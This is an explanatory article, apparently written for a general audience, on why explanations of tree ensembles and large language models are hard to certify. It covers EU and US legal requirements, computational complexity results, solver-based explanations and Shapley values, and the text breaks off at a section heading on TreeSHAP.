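# Why explanations of ensembles and large language models are hard to certify

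## What certification asks of an explanation

An ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of several simpler models, usually by a vote or a weighted sum. Many lenders score loan applications with ensembles of decision trees. A large language model, the type of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Although the two technologies have little else in common, both reach an output by combining the results of many parts, and no single part contains the reason for that output.

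That becomes a practical problem when an applicant wants a reason for a refusal in order to contest it, or when a regulator suspects that a model relies on something the law forbids. Developers respond with explanation claims, which are statements, put forward for checking, about why a model gave an output or how it reaches outputs of a certain kind. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a system meets a stated requirement, based on an audit, or examination of the evidence. Certifiers routinely do this for the strength of a beam or the error rate of a medical test. Explanation claims are harder to certify, first because of how the models are built.

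### How the models combine their parts

A decision tree is a short series of questions about the input ("Is income above €30,000?") in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Anyone can follow the path by hand. A random forest consists of several hundred such trees. The training procedure builds each tree from its own random sample of past records and considers only a random handful of input features for each question. The trees therefore make different errors, which partly cancel when the forest takes the majority answer. Suppose a forest has 500 trees, and 270 of them refuse an applicant. Each of the 270 has its own path with its own thresholds, but no single path shows why the forest refuses the applicant, which is that more than 250 trees did.

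A boosted ensemble also uses trees, but the training procedure builds them in sequence. The first tree makes a rough prediction, the second fits the errors that the first left over, the third fits the errors that remain after the first two, and so on. The model's score for an input x is a sum:

F(x) = f₀ + η · [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)]

Here f₀ is a starting value, M is the number of trees, and η is a small number that shrinks each tree's contribution. A toy model might have a starting value of zero and three trees that contribute, after shrinking, +0.6, −0.5 and −0.2. The total is −0.1, which is below a cut-off of zero, so the model refuses the application. The third tree's −0.2 makes little sense as a verdict on the applicant because it corrects the first two trees' errors. Removing either of the two negative trees would make the total positive.

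Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers, the token's running state. The states then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer a set of attention heads computes results from the current states and adds them in, and then a block of neurons does the same. Nothing replaces the state outright: every head and every neuron adds to it. After the last layer, the state of the final token fixes a probability for every possible next token. An attention head's job is to move information between tokens. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the calculation as

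Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) come from multiplying the states by three learned tables of numbers, and d is the length of a query. The head compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, the softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. If the scaled comparisons for two tokens are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the head carries over mostly what the first token holds. A neuron works on one token at a time. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, passes the sum through a fixed curve, and adds a matching amount of a learned pattern back into the state.

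Here, "component" means any part that contributes to an output, whether a tree in an ensemble or a head, neuron or learned feature in a language model. When a forest or a boosted ensemble makes a prediction, no tree receives another's output, so one can list what each tree added to the score and treat the items separately. In a transformer, a head in the twentieth layer computes its result from a state that components in the nineteen layers below have already altered. One can make the same list for a transformer, but most items on it would have been different if earlier items had been different.

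### Three kinds of explanation claim

A bank might score applications with a boosted ensemble and have a language model draft the written recommendation. Its staff could make quite different kinds of claims about a refusal.

A claim about input features relates the model's input to its output, such as "the application failed because debts exceed 40% of income." Such a claim may name a set of features that guarantees the refusal, name a change that would have reversed it, or give every feature a score. It does not describe the model's internals, and someone who can only run the model can test at least some versions of it by changing the debt figure and running the model again.

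A claim about internal components describes what happened between input and output. For the ensemble, an example is "The trees that split on postcode supplied most of the negative score." For the language model, it might be that six particular attention heads pick out the applicant's employer and pass it forward to the point where the model produces the word "refuse". Nobody can test such claims without access to the model's internals. Atakishiyev and colleagues call the study of inner workings mechanistic interpretability and distinguish it from local explainability, which concerns the reasons for a particular prediction.

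The reasons a model states in words need a separate category. An ensemble of trees produces none, but a language model will readily write "I recommend refusal because the applicant changed jobs twice in a year". That sentence is more output, generated token by token like the rest. It may describe the computation that led to the recommendation, or it may just resemble what people write after recommending a refusal. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning is not always an accurate guide, because it remains unclear whether it matches how the model reached its output.

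A certifier has to know what kind of claim an explanation makes, because different evidence would refute each kind. By rerunning the model with a lower debt figure, an examiner can learn a good deal about the claim on debt, but almost nothing about the claim on the six attention heads. The certifier also has to know the claim's scope. "Debt decided this application" is about one output, while "the model never uses nationality" covers every input the model could receive, so a thousand favourable cases do not prove it.

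### Faithful, plausible, useful, accurate

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the output. Several other good qualities are easy to mistake for faithfulness.

Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but the letter to her cites high debt. Her debts are in fact high, so the loan officer who reads the letter finds the explanation convincing. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because debt was not the reason for the refusal. An examiner who judges explanations by whether they seem sensible is measuring plausibility. When a model relies on a factor it should not use, a faithful explanation will often be less convincing than a false one.

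Suppose another letter advises an applicant to pay off a store card because his total debt is too high. He does so, applies again and gets the loan. However, the model did not use total debt. It used the number of open accounts, and paying off the card closed one. The advice helped him even though the reason given for it was wrong.

Accuracy is a property of the model's outputs. If the model predicts default and the borrower would have defaulted, the prediction was accurate even if the explanation given for it is unfaithful. An explanation may also be faithful when the decision is wrong, as in "the model refused the loan because it treated a monthly salary as an annual one". Faithful explanations of wrong decisions are often the most useful.

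### What a certifier needs

A certifier can work with a claim about accuracy because it has a defined scope, the model can fail the test, and independent examiners will get similar results. The claim might be that this version of the model correctly classifies at least 94% of cases from a specified population. An examiner can test this by running the model on a sample of cases with known answers and counting the correct classifications, without knowing anything about trees or attention heads. If the true rate is 95% and an examiner draws 2,000 cases, the standard error of the result is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000), or about half a percentage point. Two examiners who draw separate samples of that size will get results within about 1.4 points of each other nineteen times out of twenty.

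An explanation claim can have a stated scope, but it is hard to test. Examiners can eventually check a model's accuracy against outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays, but they have no record of correct reasons to compare with the explanations of a 500-tree forest. Researchers can build toy models with a known mechanism and see whether an explanation method recovers it, but this only shows how the method performs on toy models. For a model in use, an examiner has to test faithfulness indirectly, by changing inputs or interfering with components and observing the effects. Either approach requires choices, such as which inputs to change and what to put in their place, and two competent examiners can choose differently and arrive at different reasons for the same refusal.

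### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III). The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must draw up technical documentation, and two of the items that *Annex IV* requires in it bear on explanation. Point 2(b) covers the design specifications, including the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main design decisions, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Point 2(e) requires the provider to assess human oversight, including the technical measures that help deployers (the organisations that use the system) interpret its outputs.

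Neither point 2(b) nor point 2(e) requires an explanation of any particular decision. A provider could probably meet point 2(b) for a boosted ensemble with a few pages on how boosting works, what the model optimises and which inputs matter most overall. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of interpretation measures, and an examiner can confirm that the file contains one. But a tool that gives deployers plausible but unfaithful interpretations would not obviously fail.

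These duties also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both points without changing their wording. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the requirements for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason the legislators gave was that the technical standards, which would set out how an assessor should check compliance, were late. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

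The amended Act also lets small and mid-sized firms fill in a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies, the independent assessors under the Act, must accept. According to the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems these bodies currently assess, so the provider of a credit-scoring model assesses its own conformity.

Article 86 of the Act comes closer to what an applicant would want. In the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is unclear when the right begins.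 Article 86 sits in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 should govern it. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave that date in a consumer manual written before the amendment. But the right covers high-risk systems, and the rule that classes Annex III systems as high-risk now applies only from 2 December 2027. Applicants may therefore have held the right since August 2026, or they may not hold it until December 2027.

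Article 86 also places the duty to explain on the deployer. A bank that buys scores from an outside firm may have only black-box access, meaning it sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights or internal activity. The bank would then owe its customers an explanation that it cannot check for itself.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant a right to an explanation. The recast Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, entitles consumers to a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, and its rules apply from 20 November 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people an older and broader right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

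The issue in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, was what that phrase means. A mobile operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract of €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal had evidently treated her as not creditworthy. The Vienna court that heard the case saw this as a clear indication that the information was contrary to the facts. On that view, CK had an explanation that was neither faithful nor even plausible, and she had no way to prove this.

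The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert listed the personal data that the firm had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the firm was also to hand over a list of scores that the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and the six months after her own. With those items, an outsider could recompute CK's score and see whether the same rule reproduced the others.

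The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the operations were. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that one acceptable approach would be to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. If the firm claimed trade secrets, it had to show the protected material to the supervisory authority or a court, which would weigh the interests and decide how much CK could see.

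The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful. The judges did not also require that the recipient be able to verify it, although the Vienna court had asked whether this was a condition. They treated the accuracy of CK's personal data as a matter for a separate right of access. If the Vienna court established the mismatch between the two results, the firm would have to explain how it arrived at the real one, but that would be another explanation from the same source. The formula and the comparison scores on the expert's list made the explanation checkable, yet the Court found the formula on its own too complex to count as an explanation. A firm using a simple scorecard might manage to be both brief and checkable, but a firm using an ensemble of 500 trees would have to disclose the model in order to disclose "the formula".

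American law reached a similar requirement much earlier, in a world of scorecards. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific, principal reasons, and it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must relate to factors the system "actually scored", the same adverb that the European judges chose. It then accepts more than one way of picking them. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below applicants who only just passed, or for those on which she fell furthest below all applicants. An invented applicant shows that the choice can matter:

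| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 42 | 12 |

Under the first method her main problem is income, and under the second it is payment history, yet both letters would comply. This is tolerable on a scorecard, where every factor has its own points and anyone can see how the two answers arose. A tree ensemble doesn't come with points for each factor, so the lender must also choose a method for assigning them before the table can exist.

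In aviation, where certification is long established, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency set out its approach in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning and proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The concept paper defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It distinguishes what a pilot needs in flight from what developers and accident investigators need on the ground. Of the terms in that definition, "reliable" is the closest to "faithful" and the hardest to test. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, covers the objectives of explainability and approaches to achieving them. A certifier could use it to check that a developer had chosen a recognised approach, but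 this would not show that the resulting explanations are true.

### The argument against certifying explanations

Put together, the needs of certifiers and the construction of the models suggest an argument in four steps:

1. A certificate asserts something that a second examiner could check and confirm.
2. An explanation claim is true only if it is faithful.
3. When a computation is spread over many components, either faithfulness is too costly to establish, or several rival accounts pass the same test.
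4. So explanation claims cannot be certified in the way that accuracy can.

The first step is close to a definition, and few certifiers would dispute it. The second applies even if the aim is to certify usefulness, because useful advice depends on true claims about the model. Someone in CK's position may care less about whether an explanation is true than about what she could do to get the contract. But "With one fewer open account, you would have passed" is still a claim about how the model behaves when an input changes, and it is either true or false. The man with the store card got good advice because the implied claim about what would happen was true. The "because" in his explanation was false, so a certificate that covered it would have been wrong.

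The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is partly a matter of mathematics and partly one of measurement. The step can't be true of every computation with several parts, since anyone can work through three small trees on paper, but it has to hold at the sizes that banks and AI companies use. Better algorithms and faster computers may reduce the computation required, but they would not remove rival accounts, if those accounts really do pass every test the examiners have agreed on. Such rivals would invalidate a certificate that an account is *the* reason, though a certificate that the account passed a certain test could still be valid.

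The conclusion only compares explanation claims with accuracy claims, and it leaves open the possibility that some explanation claims are so limited in scope that they behave like accuracy claims. The Court's suggestion to the Vienna judges may be an example. If a firm tells an applicant that a monthly income €200 higher would have changed the result, any examiner with the model and her file can check this by changing that one number and running the model again. The argument matters a great deal if people need to know what the model was relying on, but it could be sound and still matter little in practice if most of what they need from explanations takes this simpler form.

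## Why a vote among simple models is hard to explain

Suppose a bank approves loans by a vote among three models that each check one fact about the applicant. The income model votes yes if she earns more than €30,000 a year, the record model if she has never defaulted on a debt, and the employment model if she has held her job for at least two years. The bank approves the loan if at least two models vote yes. Each model is easy to understand on its own, and so is the rule that combines their votes.

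An applicant passes all three tests and gets her loan by three votes to none. To find out which fact earned it, an examiner might change one fact at a time and rerun the vote. With an income of €25,000 she would still have won by two votes to one, and the same goes for a past default or a new job. No single change alters the result. By this test none of the three facts made any difference, although an applicant with none of them would be turned away. (How to share out causal responsibility in a unanimous vote is a puzzle of its own.)

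Sets of facts explain the approval better than single facts do. A sufficient reason is a set of input features that, held fixed, guarantees the same output whatever the other features are. Any two of her income, clean record and employment form a sufficient reason, because they secure two of the three votes. No single fact is sufficient, since the other two models could outvote the one it controls. The approval therefore has three smallest sufficient reasons, all true. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can alter the output. Each pair is also a contrastive reason, because reversing the approval takes two changes. A set of facts guarantees the approval exactly when it includes at least one feature from every contrastive reason, because otherwise changes outside the set could still reverse the result.

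Her wide margin is part of what makes this small vote hard to explain. A narrow win would have been easier. If she had just started a new job, she would have won by two votes to one, and her income and clean record would have been the only smallest sufficient reason. She would have been refused the loan if she had lost either.

### Five questions and how hard they are

Three yes/no features allow only eight possible applicants, so an examiner can answer any question about this vote by listing them all. Sixty features allow more than a billion billion applicants, which is too many to list. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how the work grows for five questions about a model and a particular input in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* They treat features as yes/no for simplicity, but their results also apply to numerical features.

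- **Check a sufficient reason.** Does holding a given set of features fixed guarantee the output? For the applicant with three votes, income and record together do, and income alone does not.
- **Find the smallest sufficient reason.** Is there a sufficient reason with at most d features? For her, there is one as soon as d reaches 2.
- **Find the smallest change.** Is there a contrastive reason with at most d features? Again the answer turns to yes at 2.
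- **Count completions.** With a given set of features fixed and the rest free to vary, what share of the combinations keeps the output the same? If only her income is fixed, the other two features have four combinations, and three of them still lead to approval, so the answer is 75%.
- **Compute a Shapley value.** What does one feature contribute on average, over all the orders in which features could be added? Her three facts play interchangeable parts, so they get equal scores.

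Computer scientists sort such questions by how the work grows with the size of the problem. A question is in the class P if some method answers it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding that proof takes far longer. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku, which may take painstaking work to solve but only seconds to check. The smallest-change question is in NP because anyone can check a "yes" by running the altered application through the model.

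A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. Checking whether a reason is sufficient is such a problem. For example, a single high earner whom the model refuses, perhaps one with a past default and a new job, proves that a high income does not guarantee approval. When the guarantee does hold, no single application can prove it. This is awkward for a certifier, because a true guarantee may have no proof as short as the counterexample that would refute a false one.

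The class #P (read "sharp P") contains questions about how many solutions exist, rather than whether one exists. Finding the smallest sufficient reason belongs to the class Σ₂ᴾ, whose questions have two layers. Here, the question is whether there is a small set of features that, when held fixed, keeps the output the same for every combination of the other features' values. A question is "hard" for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in the class. It is "complete" if it also belongs to the class.

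Bassan and colleagues compared single models with ensembles. Their linear models add up the weights of the features that are present and compare the total with a cut-off. The researchers proved most of the ensemble results below and took the rest from earlier work.

| Question | One decision tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
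| Find the smallest change | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Compute a Shapley value | P | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The row on checking a sufficient reason shows the jump most clearly. For a single tree, a program can follow every branch compatible with the fixed features and check whether the leaves it reaches, where the tree gives its verdict, all agree. For a single linear model, it can set each free feature to its least favourable value and check whether the total still clears the cut-off. Neither method works for a vote, because the value that is worst for one model may be best for another. The program then has to consider the free features in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional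 feature.

Combining neural networks causes no such jump in difficulty. Bassan and colleagues prove that several networks can be merged into a single larger one in polynomial time, so explaining an ensemble of them is in the same complexity class as explaining one network. But all five questions are already hard for a single network.

Calling these questions hard assumes that P and NP are different classes. Nobody has proved this, but Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96% in late November 2026. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve in the worst case, then raised it by a point when the two companies proved VP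 ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method handles every case of a question the table lists as hard, but because of the refutation, it no longer follows from a standard conjecture that the time must grow exponentially.

### Two linear models are enough

An ensemble needs only two linear models to become hard to explain. Suppose a lender gives applicants points for four yes/no features, worth 3, 5, 8 and 11. One model votes yes if an applicant's total is at least a target T, the other votes yes if the total is at most T, and approval needs both votes. The ensemble therefore approves only applicants whose total is exactly T. It is an odd way to lend money, but each model is as simple as a scorecard. (Bassan and colleagues use the mirror image in their proof: an ensemble that says yes unless the total equals T.)

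An applicant with none of the four features scores zero and gets a refusal. The lender tells her that nothing about her application could have changed the outcome. In the terms used above, the lender is claiming that the empty set is a sufficient reason. That claim is true only if no subset of the weights adds up to T.

The sixteen subsets of 3, 5, 8 and 11 have the totals 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 14, 16, 19, 22, 24 and 27, some of which occur twice. None of these is 10, so the lender's statement is true when T = 10.

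With T = 16 it is false. The applicant would have passed with the features worth 5 and 11, or with those worth 3, 5 and 8. The two-feature change is the smallest. The three-feature change is larger but still irreducible, because no part of it reaches 16. Both ways to reach 16 use the 5-point feature, so lacking that feature is enough to guarantee the refusal. Lacking both the 3-point and the 11-point features also guarantees it, because each missing feature rules out one of the two ways.

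We can't tell which of the totals 10 and 16 the weights can reach just by looking at the two numbers, so someone has to search. Sixty weights have 2⁶⁰ subsets, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need 36 years to try them all. Finding a subset with a given total is an NP-complete problem, so a polynomial-time method for checking the lender's sentence would let us solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time too.

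A faster search splits the 60 weights into two groups of 30, lists the roughly one billion totals that each group can produce, sorts the lists and looks for a pair that adds up to T. A large computer can do that in an afternoon, and it takes about 120 weights to bring the work back up to the scale of 2⁶⁰. The search is easier still if the weights are whole numbers below 1,000. No total can then exceed 60,000, so a program can add the weights one at a time and record which totals it can reach, which takes a few million steps. The really hard cases for two models need weights with many digits, which ordinary scorecards don't have.

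The ticking-off method works poorly for larger ensembles, though. With ten linear models, each with its own weights, the program has to track combinations of ten totals, and there may be 60,000¹⁰ of those, or about 6 × 10⁴⁷. When the weights are small whole numbers, counting completions and computing Shapley values are manageable for a single linear model, but Bassan and colleagues prove that both tasks stay #P-hard for ensembles of linear models.

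### Smaller trees or fewer trees

A developer can try to make a forest easier to explain by making each tree smaller or by using fewer trees, but only using fewer trees helps with the worst cases.

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves that forests are hard to explain by building a forest from a logical formula. The formula lists alternatives, such as "(A and B and not C) or (D and E and not A) or …", and each alternative gets a small tree that votes yes exactly when its conditions hold. If there are n alternatives, the construction adds n − 1 trees that vote yes on every input. The forest then has 2n − 1 trees, so a majority is n votes. Since n − 1 of the votes are always yes, one more yes from any of the small trees makes a majority, and the forest votes yes exactly when the formula is true.

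The majority vote now works as an "or", so the forest gives the same answer as the formula. Checking whether anything could change a yes from this forest therefore means checking whether the formula is always true, which is coNP-complete even if every alternative has only three conditions. No tree in the forest checks more than three conditions, so the difficulty comes from the voting. Bassan and colleagues show that all five questions stay hard when the base models have a small fixed size.

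With fewer trees, a more direct method is feasible. Every input ends at exactly one leaf in each tree, so a program can pick one leaf from every tree, test whether the conditions leading to those leaves can all hold at once, and add up the votes if they can. Each compatible choice of leaves describes a group of applicants who all get the same answer. To check a sufficient reason, the program looks for a group that shares the fixed features but gets the opposite answer. To find the smallest change, it looks for the group with the opposite answer that differs from the applicant in the fewest features. To count completions, it adds up the sizes of the groups.

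For k trees with m leaves each, there are mᵏ ways to pick one leaf from each tree, and the running time is of that order. Three trees with 100 leaves each give 100³, or a million, which a computer can work through in seconds. A hundred trees with 8 leaves each, enough for three yes/no questions in a row, give 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Yet the small trees have only 800 leaves in total, compared with 300 for the large ones. A good program skips many contradictory choices early, so it takes fewer steps. But k stays in the exponent, and according to Bassan and colleagues, no algorithm can remove it unless a standard conjecture about such problems is false.

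Limiting the number of trees does not make it easy to find the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for a single tree. But when the number of trees is fixed, a program can find an irreducible sufficient reason, one from which no feature can be dropped, in polynomial time. Having fewer members barely helps with ensembles of linear models. Checking a sufficient reason or finding the smallest change is already hard with two models, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard with five.

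Bassan and colleagues conclude that developers who care about explanations should prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. Following that advice would probably reduce accuracy, because few of the trees' errors would cancel out in a forest of only three. Izza and Marques-Silva tried forests of 30 to 200 trees and chose 100 because forests of that size were the most accurate.

### What solvers manage on real forests

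All these results concern the worst case. Real forests, such as those a bank trains, are not built to encode difficult formulas, so they might be much easier to explain, and for some questions they are.

The evidence comes from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. Such problems are NP-complete, but decades of engineering have made solvers very fast on many practical cases. Izza and Marques-Silva turn each path through each tree into a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, this tree votes for this class". Numbers are fairly easy to encode as intervals. If the trees only ever compare income with €20,000 and €30,000, all incomes between those thresholds have the same effect, so the solver needs only the interval. A further constraint requires a different class to win the vote.

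The solver can then test any proposed sufficient reason by fixing its features and checking whether all the constraints can hold. If they can, the solver has found a counterexample; otherwise, the reason is sufficient. To get an irreducible reason, start with every feature fixed and try to free them one at a time. In the loan vote, income can be freed because record and employment still guarantee two votes. With income free, freeing either of the others lets the solver find a refusal, so both stay fixed and the irreducible reason is "clean record and long employment".

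Izza and Marques-Silva give the example of a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease. A patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain, and weighs 70 kg. Two of the trees vote for heart disease, and their paths test arteries, circulation and chest pain, so an explanation read from the paths would list all three. But if the patient's circulation were good, the tree that tests it would test his arteries instead of his chest pain and still vote for heart disease. Blocked arteries and chest pain are therefore sufficient for the forest's prediction, and the explanation can omit circulation.

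They then tested the method on 32 public datasets with 4 to 64 features, using forests of 100 trees between 3 and 8 questions deep. Although the problem is intractable in theory, the average time to explain one prediction on a dual-core laptop was under a second for all but three datasets. The slowest dataset had 64 features and ten classes, and its forest became a formula with about 36,700 yes/no variables. Explaining one of its predictions took 2.8 seconds on average and 14.6 seconds at worst. The method beat Anchors, a popular tool that searches for short rules by trial and error and offers no guarantee, on 8,438 of 8,746 predictions.

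Izza and Marques-Silva's forests differed slightly from the ones most people use. They changed the standard software so that the trees vote instead of having their probability estimates averaged, and they left out categorical features such as occupation. A guarantee about a voting forest may not hold for an averaging one trained on the same data. For example, if two trees each give refusal a 51% probability and a third gives approval a 99% probability, the vote favours refusal but the average favours approval.

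*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares several ways to explain random forests, and its measurements show a different drawback. The figures below are averages. A "condition" is a single test such as "age above 37", so one feature can account for several conditions. The path conditions are all those the trees test to reach their predictions, including unnecessary ones.

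| Dataset | Path conditions | Conditions in the solver's sufficient reason | Conditions in Anchors' rule | Records the solver's reason covers | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, from US census data) | 107.5 | 18.8 | 3.1 | 3% | 0.81 s |
| Compas (reoffending) | 146.6 | 33.2 | 2.9 | 2% | 1.45 s |
| Australian credit | 139.1 | 38.3 | 2.5 | 9% | 0.12 s |
| Census | 241.6 | 10.8 | not available | 12% | 15.70 s |

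The solver removes most of what the paths contain in a modest amount of time, but a refused applicant in the Australian credit data would still receive a list of 38 conditions on average. Such a list seems unlikely to meet the Court of Justice's demand for a concise and intelligible explanation. Anchors gives only two or three conditions for the three datasets with results. Its rules were right for 98% or 99% of the records that matched them, which means that 1% or 2% of the people who fit the stated reason got the opposite decision.

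Much of that difference in length arises because a sufficient reason, by definition, must guarantee the prediction for every combination of the other features, including combinations that no person has, such as an age of 20 and 25 years in the same job. The solver must reject a shorter reason even if the only counterexamples are impossible applicants. Adding constraints can rule out impossible people, but someone has to decide which people are impossible, and the guarantee depends on that decision.

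### Boosted trees

Boosted ensembles are harder for a solver because their trees contribute decimal scores instead of equal votes, so the constraints must include arithmetic. Izza and Marques-Silva first tried an arithmetic encoding for random forests too, and it performed about as well as earlier programs did on boosted trees. Their large gains in speed came from replacing the arithmetic with pure yes/no logic, which was possible because every tree in a forest has one vote. Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) instead used MaxSAT, a type of solver that looks for the consistent answer with the best score. Such a solver can find the highest score the opposite decision could reach while the proposed reason is held fixed.

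*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) also describes a shortcut, called a tree-specific explanation. It adds up the worst score each tree could give on its own while the proposed features stay fixed. If that total still supports the decision, the reason is guaranteed to be sufficient. This avoids the search through combinations, but it can make reasons longer than necessary.

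Suppose one tree adds 0.5 to an applicant's score for a high income, and approval needs a total above zero. Two other trees use age. One gives −0.3 to applicants under 40 and +0.1 to everyone else, and the other does the reverse. Every applicant gets −0.3 from one and +0.1 from the other, so a high income guarantees a total of 0.3 and is sufficient for approval by itself. The shortcut counts −0.3 twice, gets −0.1, and adds age to the reason. The longer reason still guarantees approval, but it includes age, which could not have changed the outcome.

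The same work also tests tree ensembles with a solver based on answer set programming, a language for stating logical rules and searching for solutions that satisfy them. This solver sometimes outperforms SAT-based methods, but long run times and growing memory use limit it on large models. The laptop results therefore may not hold for every commercial model. A lender's boosted ensemble may have thousands of trees and hundreds of features, many more than the forests in these experiments.

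### What a solver's answer guarantees

If a solver can handle a forest and finds no counterexample, then none exists among the inputs that the encoding allows. Accuracy testing never provides this assurance. Many solvers can also log their reasoning for a second, simpler program to check. The log may be very long, but it partly makes up for the lack of a short proof when a guarantee is true.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), which deals with boosted trees, points out that the usual definition of a sufficient reason refers only to the predicted class, so the guarantee does not cover the model's confidence. With the stated features fixed, confidence in a refusal could fall from 99% to 51% as the other features change, and the reason would still count as sufficient. It therefore doesn't tell an applicant how close she came to being accepted.

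Fast answers to one question don't imply fast answers to the others. The run times above are for finding irreducible sufficient reasons. To find the smallest sufficient reason, the solver has to check many candidate sets. Counting completions requires the total number of counterexamples, but a SAT solver normally stops after finding one.

This narrows the earlier case against certification, which partly rested on the difficulty of establishing that an explanation is faithful. For a random forest of ordinary size, an examiner with the model and a laptop can confirm within seconds that a stated set of features guarantees a decision. Rival explanations are harder to eliminate. In the three-model vote, a solver that starts by freeing income returns record and employment as the reason for the loan, while one that starts by freeing employment returns income and record. Both answers are exact and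 irreducible, and they differ only because the solver went through the features in a different order.

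## What feature scores say about an ensemble's decision

In the three-model vote, the reason a solver returned depended on the order in which it tried to free the features. The Shapley value avoids that choice by averaging over every possible order. It is the best-known feature attribution, a score for each input feature that is meant to say how much it contributed to an output. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. For a model with n features, the score of feature i is

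φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's average output when we know only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the average output when we learn i as well.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with a small tree that gives a disease risk of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, learning about the fever first raises the average to 40, and learning about the cough then raises it to 80. In the other order, the cough adds 20 and the fever 40. Each symptom's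 score is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 30, and the two scores add up to the difference between 20 and 80.

An older method considered features only in the order the tree tests them. This tree tests for fever first, so fever would get 20 and cough 40. Suppose a second tree adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, and tests for cough first. Cough now matters more, but the older method lowers its score from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Lundberg and colleagues call a method consistent if a feature's score never falls when the feature matters more to the model. Shapley values are the only scores that are consistent, add up correctly and give nothing to missing features.

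### How TreeSHAP gets its speed

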